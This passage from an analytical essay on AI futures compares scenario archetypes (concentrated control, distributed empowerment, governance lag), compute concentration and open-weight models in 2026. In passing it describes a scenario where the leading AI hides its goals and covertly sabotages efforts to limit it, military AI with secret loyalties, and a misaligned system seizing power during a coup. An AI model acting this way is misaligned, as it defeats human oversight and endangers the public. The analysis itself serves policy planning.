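- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of two profiles and ignores their size. It would treat a future with 1 on every axis and a future with 5 on every axis as identical.

The choice depends on which differences matter to the user. The sum of absolute differences is easy to check by hand, which is a good reason to prefer it for scores this rough.

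This method assumes that every step on a scale is equally large. On capability, Slow Burn is two points below Augmented Growth, which is two points below Take-Off. The lower gap takes AI from beating people at a minority of cognitive tasks to matching most people at most of them. The upper gap takes it to outperforming experts at virtually everything, with advances in AI speeding up further AI research. Many people would call the upper gap much larger, but the scores only rank the levels and don't measure the distance between them.

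Giving every axis the same weight in the sum is also a choice. If an official responsible for national security counts the security axis twice, Transformation Economy and Take-Off are 11 apart, and the closest pair becomes Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, at 10. That seems right for this official, because AI mostly does what its operators want in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off the leading system hides its goals and covertly sabotages attempts to limit it.

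*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* makes a similar point about crisis scenarios: if planners don't weight them, a subject's influence depends on how many scenarios cover it. Of 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the government needed. Similarly, splitting an axis in two doubles its subject's influence. The British office did this in 2026 when it separated labour displacement from adoption. It had good reason to, because a single axis could not have recorded that Augmented Growth combines wide use of AI with few job losses. But the change also made work count for more in every distance.

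Correlated axes have much the same effect. The office's glossary says that axes should be independent, but its own evidence describes many links between them. More capable AI tends to be used more, and more use tends to displace more workers. The office admits that its scenarios generally assume the first link, and that high capability could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or habits limited use. None of the five scenarios shows that combination, since every one with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 on adoption.

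Capability, adoption and labour displacement account for 11 of the 17 points between Slow Burn and Take-Off. To some extent, adding all three scores counts the same difference three times. If a planner replaces them with their average, Slow Burn and Take-Off are about 9.7 apart, and the pair furthest apart becomes Augmented Growth and Take-Off, at about 10.7. The original result mostly reflects how much AI each world has, while the new one depends more on how well people manage it.

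Haqq-Misra and colleagues provide an extreme case in a follow-up to their ten futures for the Earth. They tag each future by whether resources are scarce, whether one person, a few or everybody rules, and whether society is hierarchical or distributed. These three axes allow 12 combinations, but the ten futures use only three. Five futures have plentiful resources, and in all five everybody rules and society is distributed, so their profiles are identical. These futures include Golden Age, a stable and equal society, and Deus Ex Machina, an aggressive technological expansion that risks becoming unstable. The distance between those two is zero, even though their descriptions are clearly different.

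Small scoring errors can also change which scenarios are closest. If the charts were right about Slow Burn's security and Augmented Growth's cooperation and the narratives were wrong, those two scenarios would be 7 apart and would replace Transformation Economy and Take-Off as the closest pair. A planner can reasonably rely on the difference between distances of 8 and 17, but not on the difference between 8 and 9.

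It is useful to check whether the same events could happen in two scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning* scored 29 AI crises against each of the five British scenarios, giving 1 if the crisis could happen as described, 0.5 if a weaker version could, and 0 if the scenario ruled it out. The scoring was a quick first attempt. Every crisis fitted at least two scenarios, but few fitted Slow Burn. For a planner preparing for emergencies, that distinguishes Slow Burn from Open Frontier more clearly than a distance of 9 between them does.

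### An illustrative coding of the three archetypes

The British axes are not ideal for placing concentrated control, distributed empowerment and accelerating governance lag. They combine control with access, and they have no separate axis for how fast institutions respond or whether anyone can hold the people in charge of AI to account. These five axes suit the three archetypes better:

- **Pace of AI progress**, from slow (1) to very fast (5).
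- **Spread of control**, from one or a few actors who direct the most capable AI (1) to many independent ones (5).
- **Spread of access and gains**, from a small minority that can use capable AI and profit from it (1) to nearly everyone (5).
- **Speed of governance**, from institutions that take many years to respond to a change in AI (1) to institutions that respond almost at once (5).
- **Accountability**, from people who direct AI and answer to nobody (1) to people whom courts, voters or others can overrule and remove (5).

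The pace and control axes are close to the two CFG uses to plot its scenarios. Accountability resembles an axis in *Capability-Based Planning* called legitimacy, which records whether an actor has the authority to use AI for a given purpose. Accountability and legitimacy can differ, since a government may have full legal authority to use AI for surveillance while no court can review what it does.

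The scores below are illustrative and do not come from any published study. Each cell gives the expected position, followed by a plausible range.

| Archetype | Pace of AI progress | Spread of control | Spread of access and gains | Speed of governance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | 4 (2–5) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–5) | 1 (1–2) |
| Distributed empowerment | 3 (1–4) | 5 (4–5) | 4 (3–5) | 3 (2–5) | 4 (3–5) |
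| Accelerating governance lag | 5 (3–5) | 3 (1–5) | 2 (1–4) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) |

Some of these positions follow from the definitions. Concentrated control must score low on spread of control and on accountability, because a world where many actors directed AI, or where voters could remove the few who did, would be a different archetype. The ranges on those axes are therefore narrow, while the ranges on the others are wider. The rulers of a concentrated world might give everybody cheap AI and a generous income, which would raise access to 4 without giving anyone a say. Their government might act very quickly because it owns the best AI, or slowly because a company has captured it.

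Distributed empowerment gets a 3 on pace because slower progress gives smaller developers more time to catch up. The Government Office for Science observes that a six-month lag between open and closed models matters less when progress is slow. Someone who expects open developers to keep up even when progress is very fast would choose a higher score.

By these scores, concentrated control and accelerating governance lag are 6 points apart, out of a possible 20, and distributed empowerment is 10 points from each of them. The first two are plausibly close, since both have fast progress, narrowly shared gains and weak accountability. But the distance also depends on the choice of axes, and adding one for whether anybody could stop a dangerous project would probably push them further apart.

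Scores like these need written reasons beside them. *Capability-Based Planning* recommends that one person argue each case in words and another turn the argument into a score, so that disagreements are about the world and not about how strictly people use the scale. It also keeps its scales short because, with few raters, a reliable order is more useful than fine but noisy detail. Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe the numbers they attach to their futures as consistent assumptions that do not rest on observation, and the same is true of the scores in the table above.

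A single profile also describes only one moment, while accelerating governance lag is defined by a trend. Subtracting the speed of governance from the pace of AI progress gives a rough measure of the gap between them, which is 4 for accelerating governance lag, 1 for concentrated control and 0 for distributed empowerment. But if a gap of 4 were shrinking, the lag would not be accelerating, so a planner needs profiles for at least two dates to place this archetype properly.

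### When the average describes neither outcome

Accelerating governance lag has an expected position of 3 on spread of control, which is misleading on its own because it averages two opposite outcomes. If institutions fall far behind, a leading company or government may use the time to build an advantage that nobody can challenge, and the world ends up at 1. Or developers may release powerful open-weight models before any rules exist, and since nobody can recall the copies, the world ends up at 5. Neither outcome matches a 3, which would mean that a moderate number of actors share control.

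A ministry that made this mistake and planned for a 3, the outcome the archetype gives least reason to expect, might design a licensing scheme for a dozen or so AI developers. At 1, the dominant developer could be powerful enough to ignore the licence. At 5, the ministry would need to license thousands of groups, many of them abroad or anonymous.

A range helps only partly, because it doesn't show which values within it are plausible. In the table, concentrated control has a 3 with a range of 1 to 5 on speed of governance, and accelerating governance lag has the same entry on spread of control. The first entry means that governance could plausibly fall anywhere on the scale, but the second should read "1 or 5". Averaging expert survey answers can hide the same difference. If five experts answer 1 and five answer 5, the average is 3, just as it would be if all ten answered 3, so a planner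 should look at the individual answers before using the average.

Simulations can make the problem worse. Haqq-Misra and colleagues ran their model many times with slightly different inputs, drawing most of them from distributions that peak at or near a central value. This works well when the analyst trusts the central value to within a few percent. If an analyst used the same procedure for spread of control in a lagging world, with a peak at 3, most of the simulated worlds would fall in the middle and very few at either end.

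It is better to split the archetype into two profiles, 5, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 5, 5, 2, 1, 2, which are 4 apart and differ only in spread of control. The version with concentrated control is also 4 away from the concentrated control archetype, so by these scores it is as close to a different type of future as it is to the other version. A planner should treat the two versions separately for any policy that depends on who controls AI. One archetype may be enough for a policy such as hiring technical staff for a regulator, because institutions are equally slow in both versions.

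## What would a future of concentrated control look like?

In a future of concentrated control, a few people, firms or states would direct advanced AI and answer to nobody outside the group. This would be a large change from the present. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

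In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a stricter version with three conditions. AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order reinforces itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. The archetype doesn't need the last condition, because governments would have to deal with a company that dominated the world for four years even if it then lost its lead.

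### Who could hold control

A single firm could pull so far ahead that customers and governments had to accept its terms. It would need a state that was friendly or too weak to interfere, and in 2026 the leading firms had neither. In June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, a leading American developer, from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then disabled them for everybody (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would return the next day (reproduced in Willison 2026).

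A single state could take over AI development, or give orders to the firms doing it, and use the resulting systems in its army, police and administration. This counts as concentrated control only if courts and voters can no longer restrain whoever runs the state.

A state and its firms could also share control, as they do in the British Take-Off scenario. In Hadshar's fictional example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors follow within months. The American government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all US AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse without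 the merger, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but don't need to.

The last variant is control by a small coalition, such as a few firms or allied governments. The two dominant companies in the British Transformation Economy scenario are close to this. Coalition members can check one another, which gives outsiders some room to play them off against each other. Outsiders lose that room if the members merge or one of them wins.

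In Hadshar's story, control passes without a coup from a state to the firms inside it while the formal arrangement stays the same, so a planner who prepares for only one variant could easily miss the change. Safeguards can also work against each other. Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials.

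### How control could concentrate

Automated AI research is the mechanism that could concentrate control fastest. If AI systems can improve AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next, a process often called an intelligence explosion. If this lets a developer make a year's progress in a month, a rival who starts three months later will be three years of ordinary progress behind. Without the speed-up, the same head start would be worth three months of progress and probably wouldn't give anyone control.

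A lot therefore depends on how strong the feedback is and whether only one developer has it. The feedback may be weak, as Hadshar acknowledges, and laggards could then catch up. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their own models are already speeding up their research. If they are right, several competitors have at least an early form of this feedback.

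Control of chips and data centres works more slowly. Developers need computing power to train and run models, so whoever owns the most chips can also deploy the most AI workers. Suppliers have power too, because they can decide whom to serve.

AI could also replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of such large undertakings must persuade many people that the work is at least tolerable. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and workers can strike. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because citizens pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear.

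In the discussion under *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one reader objects that Norway became rich from oil without becoming much more authoritarian, and expects that it would stay democratic and share the money even if resources made up 95 percent of its economy. Another replies that once popular revolt was no longer a danger, rival factions would more often feel they had to take power to survive. The first reader concedes that Norway is only one case. Its oil income is also far below 95 percent of its economy, and the state still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. The example is a good reason to think that strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive, but it doesn't show whether they would survive the loss of nearly all such incentives.

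Finally, someone could seize control. Hadshar describes three ways to do this through military AI:

- **A flawed chain of command.** Developers train the systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** The systems appear to behave normally but serve a hidden master, and they may pass the loyalty on to later systems.
- **Hacking.** An attacker with a large advantage in cyber operations disables or takes over many systems at once.

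Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which is some reason to doubt this scenario. But plotters have normally needed other people to join them or stand aside, and machines loyal to the plotters would remove much of that need. Armies could refuse to deploy systems they had not tested thoroughly, though rivalry with another power might make them rush.

These mechanisms also support one another. A firm that grows rich from automation can afford more chips and more lobbying, and if its AI advises voters and legislators, that advice may influence what they think of the firm. Nobody has to plan any of this. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* contrasts politicians who spend ten years deliberately turning a democracy into a dictatorship with companies that, under competitive pressure, release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it. The second process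 could disempower people within months, and laws against coups would not stop it.

### A lead that compounds

A small example shows how a modest difference in growth can produce a large lead. Suppose one developer has 60 percent of the computing power for advanced AI and its rivals together have 40 percent. The leader's computing power triples every year, and the rivals' grows 2.5-fold. After *t* years the leader's share is:

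*s*(*t*) = (60 × 3ᵗ) / (60 × 3ᵗ + 40 × 2.5ᵗ)

After five years, the leader has 60 × 243 = 14,580 units and the rivals have 40 × 97.7, or about 3,906, so the leader holds 79 percent of the total.

| Years | Leader's share | Leader's computing power for each unit the rivals have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 72% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 79% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.3 |

The rivals' computing power also increases almost a hundredfold in five years, and they fall further behind only because the leader's increases 243-fold. At the start, the rivals need about five months to reach the level the leader has already reached. After five years, they need about 17 months.

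A more efficient method could cancel this lead. If the rivals found a way to get the same results with a quarter of the computing power, their 3,906 units would do the work of about 15,600, slightly more than the leader has. Once the leader adopted the method too, its share of effective computing power would return to 79 percent, though the rivals would still reach any fixed level of ability sooner than before.

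If the rivals obtained the leader's model through copying or a leak, they would match its quality at once, but the leader could still run 3.7 copies for every one of theirs. That advantage might matter little in a contest to design a particular weapon or drug, where one good model may be enough, but it matters much more if power comes from the size of an automated workforce.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a similar illustration with more realistic growth rates. If the top two developers together had 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. They could not keep this up, because in the sixth year they would need more computing power than existed. Epoch AI adds that once the leaders had absorbed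 most of the supply, continuing to quadruple their computing power would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

No developer is close to the 60 percent in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

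| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the uncertainty. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

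Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs say Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone own more than two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which give Meta about 10 percent of the total, but in both sources a few companies own most of the computing power. Further up the supply chain, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors.

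OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so their position depends partly on the companies that own it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a large data centre and part of a second site from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX. An owner that wanted to dominate AI might have kept those chips for itself.

Ownership of AI chips is more lopsided by country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. These figures therefore support the variants that involve the American state more than one in which a single firm rules.

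### How far rivals trail

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than China's share of chips would suggest. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a gap of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, and a developer can't select or train for tests it has never seen. The Decoder suspects a political agenda and disputes CAISI's view that the gap is widening, since an independent index shows a roughly constant one. The dispute is mainly about the trend, and both accounts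 are consistent with a lag of several months.

Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to five months on narrow cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The gap may be wider on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, significantly below the newest frontier models.

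Model rankings also change within weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that China's lag behind the US could grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on a leading index and the best Chinese model scored 47, but a recent change in the index's methods probably explains part of the difference.

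Tom's Hardware gives two reasons why the gap might grow. The United States had tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* reports that Beijing had already rejected such accusations as baseless. It also quotes an analyst, Giulia Neaher, who credits much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. If Neaher is right, blocking distillation will slow Chinese developers less than American companies hope.

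Copying and more efficient methods can each offset part of a leader's advantage, though in the worked example neither removes its lead in computing power. The events of 2026 suggest that governments and companies can restrict copying, at least partly, but that stopping a rival from discovering a more efficient method is much harder. At the current pace of progress, a lag of four to nine months leaves several capable competitors, but it could be decisive if automated research fit a year's progress into each month.

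### Would a single developer be safer?

Some concentration might reduce other dangers. A developer without competitors could delay a release for safety tests without losing the market, so it would be under less pressure to deploy misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one organisation had AI that could help design a biological weapon, far fewer people could misuse it. Hadshar, who wants to prevent extreme concentration, takes all three points seriously and finds it unclear whether concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall.

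The contest for concentrated control could be more dangerous than ordinary competition. If everyone believes that the winner will take permanent control, they have more reason to cut corners and to attack one another before it is too late. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it during the attempt and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. That might be the ideal moment for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

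The deeper objection is that concentration removes the means of correcting errors. A sole developer has time to be careful but may not recognize its mistakes. Where power is spread out, a rival can demonstrate a better method, a court can stop a harmful project, and voters can dismiss a government. The same applies to moral mistakes. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Well-meaning leaders would not solve this, since well-meaning Victorians had those blind spots too.

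*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the loss of human influence as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring it remains. By that standard, a single project would be far less dangerous if outsiders could still inspect it, halt it and replace its managers. Because its leaders would be accountable, it would not really be concentrated control. Someone who favours a single developer on safety grounds can therefore consistently oppose concentrated control.

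The disagreement then depends on whether outside oversight would last once the project had much better AI than its overseers. Hadshar suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the most advanced systems when they are too risky to release widely. This seems necessary for a centralised project, since officials who rely on the project's own models for advice would be in the same position as the president in the Apex story. Such access may still not be enough if the project also supplies the army. Competition has a similar weakness, because a rival's warning is of little use if everyone is moving too fast to act on it.

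### What would make it last, and what would break it

Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, the generals changed sides, the public rebelled or a foreign power intervened. Advanced AI could weaken each of these threats. A government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values after death. Automated forces would have no generals to persuade, and a strike achieves little when machines do the work. A leader whose AI kept improving faster than anyone else's would have no serious foreign rival. Even without these changes, a society might become so dependent on the ruling group's systems that removing them would cause a disaster.

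All of this assumes the ruling group can trust its AI. If it can't, the group has to keep soldiers, officials and engineers as a safeguard, and those people can refuse orders. Doubts about alignment might therefore make concentrated control less stable, although they would make nearly everything else more dangerous.

Dependence on physical supplies is another weakness. A ruling group in the United States would need advanced chips from Taiwan until it could make enough of its own, so whoever controlled the Taiwanese factories could bargain with it. A ruling coalition can also split when its members no longer face a common rival and begin to compete for the top position. And if AI progress slowed, rivals would eventually catch up by copying or by inventing cheaper methods.

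Most of these weaknesses would shrink with time. While armies, factories and ministries still depend on people, a court ruling or a mass refusal to work could end concentrated control within weeks. After full automation, opponents would mostly have to hope that the rulers quarrel or the machines fail. A government worried about this archetype should therefore track how quickly its army and civil service replace people with AI, and whose AI they use, at least as closely as it tracks the market shares of AI companies.

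## What would a future of distributed empowerment look like?

Distributed empowerment requires many developers of capable AI, wide access to what they build, and people having more say over their own lives. The first two could easily exist without most people gaining any more say.

### Developers, access and power

Having many developers does not guarantee wide access. *Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes how Anthropic opened its Mythos model to only a few organisations, through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start on attackers. If twenty developers did the same with their best models, the public would have access to none of them.

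Access can also be wide when one company supplies everyone. A free assistant on every phone would help people a great deal, but the company could raise the price, change the advice or withdraw the product. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026.

People may gain little power from AI even if it has many developers and access is cheap. Suppose a hundred people apply for one job. If only one of them uses AI to write a better application, that person gains an advantage. Once all hundred use it, the letters are more polished, but the average chance of getting the job is still 1 percent. A translator could also have access to the best AI in the world and still lose every client to it.

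*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) offers a useful standard for empowerment. People are empowered if they have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives and others cannot interfere with their ability to do so. The translator has gained knowledge but falls short of this standard after losing the income needed to use it.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The name d/acc stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" here means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general.

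Buterin argues that decentralisation needs defence. Small communities can stay independent where they are easy to defend, as in Switzerland, but people are more likely to fight until the strongest party rules where attacking is easy. Spreading AI without improving defences might therefore only delay a dictatorship, because constant danger would give somebody the chance to pose as a protector and stay in charge.

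He also rejects centrally run defence, because the centre can itself be a source of danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He thinks slowing technology down works in some cases, such as nuclear weapons, but cannot work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

He illustrates the approach with a pandemic in 2042. Sewer monitoring and social media analysis have helped stop two earlier outbreaks. This time, pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and any modern medical facility can expect open-source instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months.

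This takes decades of preparation, and the objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be decades. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous ones. He has two answers:

- **Liability.** Courts would make users, and to some extent the companies that build or offer AI, pay for the harm it causes. Buterin would consider extending this to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of a catastrophe, so that everyone with a data centre or a laboratory had a reason to secure it.
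- **A hardware pause.** If liability proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permission.

The pause is in tension with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. But each signature would apply to all chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only their rivals' chips. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

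Funding is another difficulty. Companies usually charge for things they control, and d/acc aims to minimise central points of control. Buterin wants new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone, but he admits that quadratic funding, which he helped develop, was criticised for turning into a popularity contest. Under his newer proposal, jurors judge only which of two projects contributed more to a result, and by how much. AI models then estimate the comparisons that the jurors had no time to make. He prefers narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000 of them.

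### The Foresight Institute's pathway

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, turned d/acc into a scenario for 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Buterin.

In this pathway, communities run small electricity grids with solar panels and batteries. They stay connected to the main grid and sell services to it, but can disconnect instantly when it fails. AI software shifts demand between the main grid, shared batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, where people bet on whether a result will hold up.

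The pathway assumes that local systems can pay for themselves. Its most successful projects earn money by supporting the main grid rather than disconnecting from it. One reader who had researched energy systems objected that batteries were still far too expensive for storing several days of electricity, that growing food under artificial light was inefficient, and that most scientists would probably rather specialise. If this reader is right, many communities would need subsidies, and their funders would gain influence over them.

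Petrini and Erkers acknowledge a problem they call resilience inequality. Rich communities can afford backup power for several days, while poor ones remain vulnerable to every failure. In that case the technology would be decentralised, but much of the empowerment would go to people who already had money.

### The danger of many holders

The main objection to spreading powerful AI is that it takes only one reckless or malicious holder to cause a catastrophe. If each of *n* independent holders has a yearly chance *p* of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is:

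*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each holder has a probability *p* of 0.1 percent of causing a catastrophe during the year, the chance that all 1,000 holders get through it safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 1 percent for 10 holders. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so the table shows how the risk changes with it.

| Holders | 0.1% each | 0.01% each | 0.001% each |
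|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A supporter of d/acc would reply that defence lowers *p*. To keep the risk at 1 percent while going from 10 holders to 1,000, defences would have to make each holder a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe. That is a large reduction, but a single defence can work against many holders at once. Clean indoor air makes every airborne virus less dangerous, whoever released it, and a software fix works against every attacker who relied on the flaw. The weakness of this reply is that defenders have to anticipate the kind of attack.

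Holders' risks are also correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of AI makes catastrophes easy, giving each holder a 1 percent yearly chance of causing one, and a 90 percent chance that it adds no danger. Each holder's chance still averages 0.1 percent, but the first-year risk from 1,000 holders falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten the AI adds no danger. Testing is very valuable here because it might reveal which kind of AI it is before 1,000 people have it.

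Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. If 990 of them were harmless and the other ten each had a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the average would again be 0.1 percent and the total risk would be 65 percent. Stopping those ten would remove the danger, but it would be difficult because the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who is running it.

The table also leaves out the danger that a few holders will dominate everyone else. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the work on gradual disempowerment described below, discussed domination and chaos as two catastrophes to avoid. If a world with ten holders also had a 3 percent yearly chance that one of them took permanent control, its total yearly risk would be about 4 percent. A world with 1,000 holders and excellent defences, where the table puts the risk at 1 percent, could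 then be safer, provided that spreading AI nearly eliminated the danger of domination. Without those defences it would be far more dangerous, so this reply depends on the one about defence.

The ten holders may also be riskier than average. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and safety laws usually exempt them. If ten militaries each had a 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the combined risk would be 9.6 percent a year.

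Governments may not be able to keep the number of holders at ten. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks of Project Glasswing, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Their task may have been easier because they knew which software to examine. Still, their results suggest that restricting one model does not necessarily restrict access to its capabilities.

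### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by several months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI improves more each month than it used to.

In July, British and American government testers found a larger difference in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of exploiting known browser flaws, while the American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

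In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and if the true success rate is one in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks, while the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards. A criminal without the testers' access may get more use from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

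Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that Chinese open models cannot yet do much damage and that a ban would be unenforceable. It recommends preparing for powerful models that anyone can download and use without guardrails. CFG similarly argues that open weights help prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences.

American companies have adopted these models quickly. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report that two Republican House committee chairs released in November after a seven-month investigation. In August, 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical of American business, but its figures also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers.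 On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year, according to Just Security.

Price is a major reason companies choose Chinese models, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Companies also like being able to modify the models. Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool, Cursor, on a version of Kimi, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. Both companies now have more bargaining power because they have an alternative to American suppliers, but that doesn't necessarily give Airbnb's customers or support staff any more.

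Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a good laptop. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. By releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own computers. Most individuals will therefore still use such a model through a company, though they may have several companies to choose from.

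Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that House committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They warn of flaws that ordinary security tests may miss and of a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, adds that Chinese systems can spread the Communist Party's ideology abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

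Uren finds the argument about hidden flaws vague, because any AI system might have them, wherever it comes from. DoorDash, another company in the investigation, told the committees that it treats all its models' output as untrusted. Running a model on American computers also addresses the worry about sending data to China, though it would not remove a flaw that someone had hidden in the weights.

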